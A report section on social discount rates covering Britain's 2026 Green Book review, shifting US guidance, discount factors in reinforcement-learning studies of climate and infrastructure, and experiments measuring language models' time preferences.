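An AI system preparing a public appraisal will seldom have to choose between Stern and Nordhaus, because a finance ministry has usually set a rate already. In Britain the rate comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last revised on 28 October 2026. Government departments and their arm's length bodies must follow it when they propose significant public spending, and it also applies to appraisals of new regulations. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, and many English local authorities require it in their own rules. The council with the flood barrier may therefore have less freedom to choose a rate than this report has assumed so far.

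### How Britain arrived at 3.5%

The Treasury's interest in discount rates goes back to the early 1970s, when, as Freeman and Groom recount, it was worried that nationalised industries earned much lower returns than private companies. Its early rates were based on the social opportunity cost, meaning what the money could have earned elsewhere. In 2003 it switched to a rate built from social preferences and set it at 3.5%:

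3.5% = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1%

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, with δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%. The last 1% is the allowance for catastrophe described earlier, whose origins Freeman and Groom found unsatisfactory. The growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 and stayed in the formula for 23 years, although consumption grew more slowly in the later part of that period.

The 3.5% rate applied to the first 30 years of a project. It then fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75, to 2.5% for years 76 to 125, and further after that. For very long projects, analysts also had to repeat the calculation with δ at zero.

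By 2025 several groups had complained to the Treasury that its approach undervalued projects with late benefits. That December, the Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom to review whether the system was fair to what ministers call transformational investments (Dunton, 2025, *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*). It also asked them whether it should return to a rate based on the social opportunity cost. One of the submissions, CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), advised against this, and Freeman and Groom agreed. They thought a rate based on social preferences followed from the rest of the Green Book, which defines value for money in terms of social welfare.

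### What the 2026 review recommended

Freeman and Groom kept δ and the 1% addition for risk, but raised η, lowered the growth forecast and added an adjustment for rare disasters. Their headline rate is half a percentage point below the old one.

| | Old Green Book | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
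| Wealth effect, ηg | 2% | 1.875% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate for a riskless project | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

Lower growth alone would have reduced the rate by half a point, but the higher η cancels most of that. Freeman and Groom then round the riskless rate up from 1.875% to 2%, which removes the remaining difference. Their checks against bond yields and other evidence supported the 2% figure. The whole cut therefore comes from the disaster adjustment, which allows for the extra value of money in a deep slump. This adjustment is one of the least certain numbers in the table, and Freeman and Groom put its plausible range at −1% to 0%.

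The 1% for risk is still 1%, but it is now a risk premium, which lowers the value of benefits that tend to arrive when the economy is doing well. It used to cover a mixture of catastrophe, mortality and obsolescence. Forecasts of benefits now account for obsolescence, and individual mortality is no longer included. The 1% is a compromise between the lower estimate based on social preferences and the higher one based on market returns, and it matches the survey answers.

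Freeman and Groom recommend a gentler decline than before for distant years. The table applies each schedule to the council's £10 million barrier.

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of £50 million in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Green Book | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £7.3 million |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £9.8 million |
| Recommended, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £23.7 million |

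These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own column. The analyst discounts the £50 million at 2.5% from year 60 back to year 30, and at 3% from year 30 to today. Software that looked up the rate for year 60 and applied it to all 60 years would get £11.4 million and approve the barrier, which narrowly fails when the rates are applied correctly.

The social insurance rates are for projects, such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits come mainly in disasters. The risk premium for these projects is −0.5%, so the rate starts at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom want these rates to be used rarely, and a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies. This requirement matters because the classification can add more to a project's value than any improvement to the project itself. The lower rate more than doubles the value of the council's barrier, which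 gives the council a strong reason to describe it as insurance. An AI system can assemble the evidence, for example by estimating how much of the flood damage would come in years when residents are already poor, but under these rules it could not grant itself the lower rate.

### Scarcity, fairness and health

Freeman and Groom want the discount rate to reflect only how far in the future a benefit is and how risky it is. Many people would like the rate to protect the environment or help poorer regions, but Freeman and Groom would account for those aims, and everything else, in the value of the benefits.

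Analysts should raise the price of scarce natural goods over the life of an appraisal, by default as fast as incomes grow. Suppose a wetland provides services worth £1 million a year today. If incomes grow at 1.5% a year, a year of those services will be worth about £1.56 million in 30 years, which has a present value of £644,000 when discounted at 3%. Without the price increase, the present value would be £412,000. An analyst who raised the price and also used a low "green" discount rate would count the scarcity twice. No amount of money can make up for some losses, and for these Freeman and Groom suggest setting a physical target and using the cost of meeting it as the price.

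Welfare weights account for fairness between rich and poor by counting a pound for more when it goes to someone with a low income. Freeman and Groom would use 1.25 both for these weights and for η in the discount rate. A pound given to a person with half the income of another then counts for about 2.4 times as much. They report that departments use welfare weights inconsistently, and that many of the experts they consulted thought the guidance on weights and relative prices was underdeveloped. This weakens the case for a single rate, because a department that applies the standard rate without adjusting benefits accounts for neither scarcity nor fairness.

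Health would also lose its separate 1.5% rate. Analysts would convert QALYs into pounds, increase the value of a QALY by about 2% a year, and discount at the ordinary rate. If that rate is 3.5%, the result is almost the same as before. At 3%, a QALY gained 30 years from now would count for about 75% of one gained today, up from 64%, which would favour preventive medicine.

Whether health should be discounted in the same way as money is still disputed. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* includes one contributor's argument that people can't save health for later, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age. These people have no preference for earlier health that a discount rate could represent, but the Treasury's method doesn't require one, because most of its rate reflects growing incomes and risk.

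### Beyond 125 years

The recommended schedule stops after 125 years because small errors in the rate matter too much beyond that point. A cost of £1 billion in 200 years is worth about £12 million today at 2.25% and about £19 million at 2%, and nobody can estimate the right rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. For projects that last this long, such as nuclear decommissioning, Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis, the direct calculation described earlier for choices too large for a single rate.

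They recommend the same for transformational projects of any length, since these may change the growth rate on which the discount rate is based. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries had raised a similar doubt in *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, questioning whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring about fundamental change.

An AI system could make welfare analysis cheaper, because much of the expense is in building and running scenarios. But the analyst would still have to choose δ and η, and would set them inside a model instead of reading a rate from a published table. Anyone checking the work would have to look for those choices in the code.

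### What ministers adopted

Under the review's terms of reference, HM Treasury could reject the recommendations. In September 2026 it announced that it would cut the headline rate to 3%, and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed this in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They also committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

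Ministers did not fully accept eight of the recommendations, so the June report is not a statement of the official rules. An AI system could easily mistake it for one, because it is detailed, recent, published on a government website and written as a list of instructions. The system should take the longer-term rates, the treatment of insurance projects and the rules on sensitivity tests from the October edition of the Green Book.

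Older documents can be just as misleading. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, in the version that accompanied the February 2026 Green Book, gives the rate as 3.5% and supplies a table of discount factors for analysts to multiply by their costs and benefits. A system that retrieved this table would produce an appraisal that looked correct but used the wrong rate. A language model relying on memory would probably make the same error, since almost everything written about British appraisal between 2003 and mid-2026 gives 3.5%.

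The change has already caused confusion about what a discount rate does. Three days after the September announcement, the Conservative MP Alex Burghart asked how it would affect the total cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The government answered, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments had not changed and still averaged £101 million a year in today's money. Only their present value had changed. If the payments were level, that value would rise from about £2.8 billion at 3.5% to about £3.2 billion at 3%. A lower rate makes both long-term liabilities and long-term benefits look larger, so a system comparing appraisals from before and after October 2026 has to recalculate one set at the other's rate.

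### The American reversals

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. The 2003 edition called for two calculations, one at 3% and one at 7%. The 3% was an estimate of the rate at which people trade present for future consumption, based on the yield on long-term government bonds after inflation. The 7%, meant for regulations that mainly displace investment, was an estimate of what private capital earns before tax. If a rule affected later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower rate.

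The Biden administration replaced this in November 2023 with a single rate of 2%, which declined slowly for effects in the distant future. Bond yields had fallen since 2003, and the new rate reflected yields over the previous 30 years. The administration also dropped the 7% rate. An agency that expected a rule to displace investment would instead raise the rule's estimated cost by up to 20% and then discount at 2%.

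President Trump's executive order on deregulation of 31 January 2025 directed the budget office to revoke the new edition and reinstate the one from 2003. The instruction included no new estimate of either rate.

The prevented flood loss in the council's example is worth £15.2 million at 2%, so an American agency would have found the barrier worth building in 2024. A year later, the same agency would have rejected the barrier, because the prevented loss is worth £8.5 million at 3% and £0.9 million at 7%.

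Critics of the 7% rate object that private returns include compensation for risk, and sometimes monopoly profits, neither of which measures how much society should discount a safe benefit. They also doubt that regulations displace investment one for one when capital can flow in from abroad. At 7%, a benefit 100 years away is worth about a thousandth of the same benefit today, so effects that distant barely count. The 3% rate has a different weakness, which is that it is based on bond yields from the 1970s to the early 2000s.

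Critics of the 2% rate reply that the later yields were just as unrepresentative, because central banks had pushed them down by buying bonds. Freeman and Groom accept that such purchases distorted British yields. Another objection is that 2% is a rate for safe benefits, while the benefits of most regulations are uncertain and may rise and fall with the economy. This second objection is stronger, and the British review addresses it by adding a percentage point for risk to its riskless rate, which is also 2%.

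Britain and the United States both arrive at 3%, but the British rate consists of 2% for time and growth and 1% for risk, while the American rate contains no premium for risk. An AI system that searched for "the 3% social discount rate" could easily use one country's justification to support a calculation for the other.

Other governments combine the same components differently. Norway's 2014 rules set rates that include risk, at 4% for the first 40 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. A French commission in 2013 recommended a riskless rate of 2.5% plus a project-specific premium, which brought the rate to 4.5% for projects whose benefits moved in step with the economy. Freeman and Groom find the French principle attractive but note that officials have rarely used such premiums where guidelines provide them. There were practical reasons for a uniform 1% premium in Britain, which has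 little good evidence on how the benefits of public projects vary with the economy. An AI system might help collect that evidence.

### When an AI system prepares the appraisal

Governments have begun to use AI on regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to identify federal rules that the law no longer required, and that the housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. Deciding whether a statute requires a rule involves no discounting, but an agency drafting a major rule must publish an analysis of its costs and benefits. The official discount rates apply to that analysis even if AI writes the first draft.

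There are good reasons for the system to use the prescribed rate. A government that compares a hospital with a railway needs the same rate for both, or the choice will depend on who did the calculation. For this reason, Freeman and Groom would forbid public bodies to set their own rates, except for differences in risk and timing that the Treasury has approved. Ministers can also be questioned about an official rate, as Burghart's question shows, whereas nobody in Parliament answers for a preference that a model acquired in training. An economist who privately favours 1% distorts a few appraisals, but a model that applied 1% across Whitehall would shift the whole investment programme towards projects with late benefits, without any vote or announcement.

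Whether the system should also show results at other rates is less clear. The American rules of 2003 require results at two rates. Freeman and Groom oppose showing results at any other rate, and recommend ending even the old test with δ at zero. They reason that a present value is meant to express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and a figure at another rate does not do that. For projects that affect later generations, they would have analysts publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year and leave fairness to a separate discussion.

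Their advice makes selective quotation harder, though they do not stress this. When an appraisal contains several present values, a project's promoter can quote the most favorable one. An AI system makes this problem worse because it can easily produce a hundred variants.

But the council's barrier also shows that a single figure can hide how much a decision depends on the discount rate. On the recommended schedule, the barrier loses £0.2 million. If Freeman and Groom had kept the riskless rate at 1.875%, with the same reductions after year 30, it would gain £0.6 million. With δ at zero, it would gain £3.2 million. The decision thus depends on a judgement about rounding, and councillors could not know that from the undiscounted figures of £10 million now and £50 million in 60 years. Freeman and Groom would stop testing other rates because long-term appraisals are "hypersensitive" to the rate,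 but that sensitivity is a reason to keep testing them.

The system can meet both concerns by keeping the official result separate from everything else. The appraisal would contain one present value, at the prescribed rate, alongside the undiscounted figures for each year. A covering note could add the break-even rate, which for the barrier is about 2.7%, and the result with δ at zero. The system should include this note for every long-term project or for none. If it mentioned other rates only when a project failed at the official one, it would favour spending, just as if it had changed the rate. If the government has prohibited such figures in its official papers, the system should leave them out but still answer a councillor who asks how close the decision was.

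An official may also press the system to depart from the rules. Suppose the council's project manager asks it to use 2.5% throughout, which would turn the barrier's small loss into a gain of £1.4 million. The system can do the calculation, since the manager may have a legitimate reason to want it. But it should not present the result as a Green Book appraisal, because the people who approve the money would then think it followed the rules.

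## Learning systems tried on long-term public problems

A treasury can prescribe the rate for an appraisal, but researchers who train a system to set carbon prices or schedule road repairs usually choose its discount factor themselves. Recent studies of climate policy and infrastructure include little explanation of that choice. In some of them, the year the simulation ends matters more than the discount factor.

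### Climate policy

In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) trained a group of systems to act as countries. Each year from 2016 to 2050, every country decides how hard to cut emissions from energy, methane and land use, and how much to spend on adaptation. Its reward is minus the sum of its climate damage and the cost of these measures. The discount factor of 0.999 a year implies an annual discount rate of 0.1%. The main text doesn't explain this choice or report results for any other value. The rate equals Stern's δ, but it should be compared with Stern's 1.4% rate for money because the reward counts costs.

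This simulation stops in 2050, and Lassen and colleagues add the climate damage of the following 15 years to the final step, so nothing after 2065 counts. γ hardly matters before 2050, because a reward in the last year keeps 97% of its weight. The system therefore behaves like a planner who barely discounts for fifty years and ignores everything later, including the council's flood, due in 2086. A planner who applied a rate of 0.1% to an endless future would put 95% of the total weight on those later years.

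*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) uses a model called JUSTICE, in which 12 world regions make yearly decisions from 2015 to 2300. The regions share two rewards, one for low global temperature and one for high global output, and training produces 22 policies that balance them differently. The paper includes a formula containing γ but doesn't give its value in the text or the appendices.

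The missing value of γ matters because the benefits come so late. Under the policy that Biswas and colleagues select as best for the climate, output starts lower than under the alternatives and recovers after 2150 as damage falls. Output in 2150 has 26% of the weight of output in 2015 if γ is 0.99, but only 0.1% if γ is 0.95. The JUSTICE policies also cut emissions sooner and faster than those from RICE50+, an established economic model. Biswas and colleagues see this as support for the criticism that such models undervalue early action. But part of the difference could come from discounting, and readers can't tell how much without knowing γ.

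The reward is also flawed because it counts output instead of consumption. According to the main text, regions choose their own savings rates, so a region could save all its income without lowering its reward. (According to the appendix, savings rates come from historical data, which would avoid this problem.) Changing γ would not correct the reward, which would still give no value to consumption.

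The newest of these studies, *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026), compares seven methods for choosing a global carbon price in seven five-year periods from 2025 to 2060. Each policy's score is the undiscounted sum of its rewards, which penalise warming above 1.5°C, a measure of policy cost, unequal emissions between regions and sudden rises in electricity prices. One of the methods, a reinforcement learning controller, uses a separate discount factor for training.

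That controller set the carbon price to zero in every period and scored −0.85. A conventional search method found a way to stay below 2°C in all ten of its runs, but its typical best score was worse, at −0.90, even with no discounting. This may be partly because the score stops in 2060, before much of the harm from earlier emissions occurs, though errors in the simulator also make the scores unreliable.

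### Roads, bridges and fish

Only one of the studies of physical infrastructure and natural resources considered here reports a proper test of γ. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems*, trained a system to plan 20 years of repairs for 68,800 stretches of city road on a budget of $200 million a year. Average road quality over the period was 5.62 out of 10, compared with 5.46 for a method that planned one year at a time and 4.55 for a policy of always repairing the worst roads first.

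Fard and Yuan then trained the system with γ at 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Higher values led to slower improvement at first but better roads at the end. They suggest that agencies choose γ based on whether they care more about the near term or the long term. They don't say which value produced the headline result.

With yearly steps, the six values imply annual rates of 0%, 11%, 43%, 100%, 233% and 900%. Fard and Yuan tested nothing between the first two, where nearly all the rates that economists argue about lie. They had little practical reason to leave this gap. Training took about 97 minutes on an ordinary workstation, so seven more runs, at rates from 1% to 7%, would have taken about half a day.

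The test also casts doubt on their claim that the system succeeded because it planned for the long term. Even with γ at 0.1, which gives little weight to anything beyond the next year, the system eventually did better than the method that planned one year at a time. Some of the gain probably comes from another feature, such as its ranking of repairs by improvement per dollar.

Because the annual budget is fixed, γ affects which roads the city repairs but not how much it spends. Without a fixed budget, γ can also affect spending. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), for example, describes a system that chooses once a year whether to maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace part of a bridge. Rehabilitation costs 1,000 units and a failure costs 100,000. At a discount rate of 3%, a failure 50 years away counts for about 22,800 units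 today. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 515, so a system with that setting would not pay for rehabilitation now even if rehabilitation were certain to prevent the failure.

In fisheries, a high discount rate can make extinction the best policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) trained systems to set yearly fishing quotas that maximise the discounted total catch. In the simplest version of this problem, the best policy is to stop fishing when the stock is below a target and catch everything above it. Suppose that a small stock grows by 30% a year, that growth slows steadily to zero as the stock approaches its natural size, and that fish have a fixed price and cost nothing to catch. The best target is then

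½ × (1 − r/0.3)

as a share of the natural size, where r is the annual discount rate. The target is 50% with no discounting, 45% at 3% and 31% with γ at 0.9. Once γ falls below about 0.77, the target is zero, because money from selling the last fish is worth more to the planner than any catch their offspring could provide.

The table compares the four studies with the most complete descriptions.

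| Study | Problem | Step | γ | Implied annual rate | Reason given | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassen and colleagues | Emission cuts, 2016–2050 | 1 year | 0.999 | 0.1% | None in the main text | None in the main text |
| Biswas and colleagues | Emission cuts, 2015–2300 | 1 year | Not stated | Unknown | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Carbon price, 2025–2060 | 5 years | 1, for scoring | 0% | None in the main text | None in the main text |
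| Fard and Yuan | Road repairs over 20 years | 1 year | 0.1 to 1 | 0% to 900% | Depends on the agency's priorities | Six values |

Economists who build climate models usually treat the discount rate more carefully. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to a recent version of Nordhaus's DICE model, uses a constant rate and explains that a changing one would make the effect of AI harder to isolate. Because the discount rate is so disputed, the paper then repeats the analysis at three other rates, including the average recommended by philosophers.

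### Nudging people who discount hyperbolically

A public system may also need to estimate the time preferences of the people it deals with. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) considers an app that encourages people to do their physical therapy instead of, say, watching television. At each step, the app either sends a nudge, which makes the person temporarily more patient, or does nothing. It needs to predict when the person would give in to the distraction without a nudge.

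Moore and colleagues assume that people discount a reward t steps away by the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt). This makes planning slow, so they looked for a constant discount factor that the app could use in its model of the person. They wanted one that would never lead the app to miss a necessary nudge, and that would cause as few unnecessary nudges as possible. Their answer is

γ = 1/(1 + k)

This factor is the hyperbolic discount over the first step, where the curve is steepest. A constant factor this low never overstates how much the person values the goal relative to a nearer distraction. The usual alternative in economics, e^(−k), is even lower, so it also avoids missed nudges but causes more unnecessary ones.

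Suppose k is 1, a distraction is available now, and the goal is worth 1 and two steps away. The person values the goal at 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The app values it on the person's behalf at 0.25 with the first formula and 0.14 with the second.

| Value of the distraction | What the person would do alone | App with γ = 0.50 | App with γ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Give in | Nudges | Nudges |
| 0.3 | Reach the goal | Nudges unnecessarily | Nudges unnecessarily |
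| 0.2 | Reach the goal | Leaves the person alone | Nudges unnecessarily |

The proof assumes that outcomes are certain, that actions take no effort and that, in the app's model, a nudge makes the person perfectly patient. Moore and colleagues relaxed the assumptions about people's behaviour in 5,000 simulated trials, in which the app also had to learn how actions led to outcomes. A constant discount factor did better than a hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their valuations more accurately but led the app to miss more necessary nudges. Given the true effects of each action, it did as well as possible, so its weakness was its sensitivity to errors in what the app had learned.

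All the people in these trials were simulated, and they never abandoned a plan merely because time had passed, though real hyperbolic discounters may. The method also requires an estimate of k for each person, perhaps from a questionnaire. It treats a missed nudge as worse than an unnecessary one, which may suit patients who asked for help, but a council that nudged all its residents would annoy people who had not asked.

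The γ in this method is the person's discount factor, and the app's objective has a separate one. A health service could assume that a patient's factor is 0.5 per step and still discount the patient's later health at the official rate. If an engineer copied the 0.5 into the app's objective, the app would discount later health as steeply as the patient does.

### Learning from people's choices

A system could instead use people's behavior today to learn how much weight to give future people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* describes an online experiment that tested how people act when they know an algorithm is learning from them. Participants played dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Their choices trained an algorithm whose decisions then affected the payments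 of later participants.

People who knew this behaved more generously, choosing equal divisions significantly more often, but only if the algorithm's later choices could also harm them. Knowing only that the algorithm would affect a later group did not have this effect.

This is a bad sign for any system that learns its concern for the future from present behaviour. Most of the council's residents won't be alive in 2086, so they face little risk from a system they have taught to neglect floods. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence, because its "future generation" consisted of later participants, not anyone's descendants, and it measured how people share money rather than how much they discount the future.

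Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses other ways to make AI account for later generations. One is to ask people in many countries how they would weigh present costs against distant benefits, and build their answers into the system's objective. Another is to make humanity's long-term interests the system's goal, whatever people now prefer. Hauser thinks this could overcome human bias, but also asks what limits a paternalistic AI planner should have. The survey fits better with a council's right to set δ, though answers will differ between cultures and someone must still decide how to combine them.

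Hauser expects AI to help cooperation more by designing rules than by taking part. In the experiments Hauser reviews, adding AI players never made groups much more cooperative than all-human groups. But in a 2025 experiment by Koster and colleagues, an AI system that redistributed the gains from a shared resource sustained cooperation better than rules designed by people. It rewarded people in proportion to their contributions when the resource was small and shared more equally as it grew. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that an AI planner setting taxes improved both equality and productivity over a baseline, even as the taxpayers adapted.

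Neither study involved generations that never meet. Cooperation in such games often depends on people returning favours, and people in 2086 can't repay anyone living now. Hauser therefore suggests institutions whose members overlap in age, so that each group supports the ones before and after it. AI would adjust the price of each kind of support, and could also mediate between older and younger citizens over who pays for long-term investments. These proposals are untested, and Hauser warns that running more AI to find solutions uses energy and may add to the burden on later generations.

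### How far to trust the simulations

An optimiser can select policies that score well only because of errors in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues found faults in the software behind their carbon price study. In one check, bypassing a faulty routine changed the recorded temperature for 2060 under one policy from −0.7°C to 2.0°C. Policies with such impossible temperatures had already entered the list of best compromises between cost and warming. Adjusting γ could not have compensated for these faults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they would have to repeat the whole search with corrected software, because the false results had also guided which policies the methods tried next.

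Lassen and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a slower climate model. To check its accuracy, they ran 1,000 of the emission paths from training through both, and the two ranked the paths almost identically. This is good evidence that the imitation is accurate, but it does not test the economic assumptions. In their simulation, which they describe as deliberately simplified, damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so tripling the warming multiplies the damage by 81. If damage rose with the square of warming, tripling the warming would multiply it by nine.

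Biswas and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of JUSTICE. They call the drastic early emissions cuts in its policies infeasible, and offer the policies as a range of options for discussion rather than as recommendations. The model's regions all pursue the same global rewards, whereas real countries would put their own interests first.

Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure, and that exact methods generally do as well or better on problems small enough for them to solve. Researchers can test a learning system on such a problem by comparing its answer with the exact one, as the fishery study did when it compared learned quotas with the known mathematical optimum. A council could ask for the same test on a simplified version of its own problem before relying on the system for the full version.

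Koster and colleagues went further: they developed their system's rules with simulated players, then had real people play under them. A road agency could run a comparable trial by using a learned repair plan in one district and its usual plan in another. It would see early results within a few years. But in Fard and Yuan's study, the learned plan produced worse roads than its main rivals for the first four years, so an agency that stopped the trial then would reject the plan that did best over twenty.

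## The time preferences language models already show

Someone chose the discount factor in the studies of carbon prices and road repairs, but a language model's advice can favour early or late benefits without anyone having chosen that. Researchers have tried to measure this preference with methods that psychologists use on people.

### From choices to a discount curve

Researchers usually test time preferences by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and repeating it with many amounts and delays. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or an amount between $500 and $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the indifference point, which is the later amount at which a model would choose either option equally often. Dividing $1,000 by that amount gives the weight that the model puts on money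 at that delay.

Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, and also between $1,000 now and $3,500 in five years. The weights on future money are then 0.67 at one year and 0.29 at five. A constant rate of 50% a year fits the first answer, but at that rate the five-year amount would be about $7,600. The hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + kt), with t in years, fits both answers when k is 0.5.

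Mazeika and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to each model's weights. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the constant-rate curve poorly. As models grew larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the constant-rate curve worse. But the main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only those whose answers did.

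Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic discount curve does not show this, because it can still be very steep. With k at 0.5 a year, a hyperbolic curve gives less weight than a constant 3% rate to every date in the next 145 years or so. The curve's shape is better evidence that a model might recommend a plan now and advise against it when the time comes to act.

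Other tests have found less consistent choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow the expected pattern of being more willing to wait for a larger premium and less willing to wait through a longer delay. An early study, Goli and Singh's *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 ignored the interest on offer. GPT-4 responded to it but was more impatient than people, though it was less impatient when it had to explain its choices.

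### Telling a model to be patient

A council might try to correct a model's time preference with an instruction. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. Each model saw eight questions, each offering a choice between one sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier sum fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last, and the model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. The researchers then added instructions such as "you need to be future-oriented" or "you need to be present-oriented".

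The answers were converted into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible difference between the two instructions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. Both are reasoning models, but two cases are weak evidence that reasoning was the cause. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

The two responsive models also reacted to instructions that didn't mention patience, becoming more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. A council would not want its discount rate to depend on the job title in a prompt. Almost any question it asked about floods would also describe a disaster, which could make the model less patient.

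The test is too coarse to show whether a model's discount rate is close to an official one. A model gets the top score of 0.95 if it prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week. A factor of 0.95 over those three weeks is equivalent to a discount rate of about 140% a year, so Stern and Nordhaus would give the same answer as someone with an annual rate of 100%. The sums are also tiny, and Mazyaki and colleagues note that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

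When the models were asked to explain their choices, only Grok referred to a discount rate. It used the symbol r without giving it a value, and discounted the one-week payment by one week but the four-week payment by only three. A DeepSeek model explained that it would wait for the later payment once the early one fell to 14 cents. It therefore preferred 15 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, which implies a discount rate of more than 14,000% a year.

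### A model that is both patient and impatient

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists had used in a 1999 study of heroin patients. The score, k, is the steepness of the hyperbolic weight per day, which the table converts to a rate over the first year.

| Respondent | k per day | Weight on money one year away | Discount rate over the first year |
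|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.63 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.52 | 91% |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 0.17 | 475% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 0.10 | 913% |

The models look patient only when compared with the people. The questions cover delays of days and months, so it would be unreasonable for the council to extend the curve in the top row to 60 years. If it did, the £50 million flood loss would be worth about £1.4 million today, far too little to justify the £10 million barrier.

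The researchers also tried a finer test on Alibaba's two Qwen models. They raised the later sum until the model changed its answer, up to 20 times the sum available today. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, both higher than the human score on the questionnaire, although it had looked about five times as patient as people on the original questions. One possible reason for the difference is that models have learned how a patient person answers the questionnaire, which has been in print for decades.

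When asked to reason first, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in response to the amounts on 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without reasoning. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week because the $31 was available immediately. In another, answering as a heroin patient, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 today when the later sum was $924 as when it was $925, but it chose to wait for the $925. A model's written reasons may therefore be a poor guide to the time preference in its choices.

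### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 investment questions each. Every question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most stated a time horizon. If the horizon was one, two or five years, only the early payment could arrive in time, so a sensible adviser would choose it.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model whose internals the researchers later examined, chose the late payment about half the time. At those horizons it almost always picked whichever option was listed first, so it was not weighing the two. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

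The Claude models switch abruptly to the late option at a horizon of ten years. The researchers take this as evidence that the models succeed by following a crude rule, "under ten years, choose the short term", rather than by reasoning about the deadline. But the late payment arrives in exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch there. A test with late payments due in seven or twelve years would distinguish the two explanations.

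When the question stated no horizon, the order of the options mattered a great deal for some models.

| Model | Chose the late payment when it came second | Chose the late payment when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked the second option, so its 55% rate of choosing the late payment, averaged over both orders, is weak evidence of a preference for waiting. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such behaviour as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and found that averaging over both orders made a model's other choices easier to predict. Indifference may explain Sonnet's choices, but it can't explain those of the Qwen model, which chose by position even when one option could not pay out in time.

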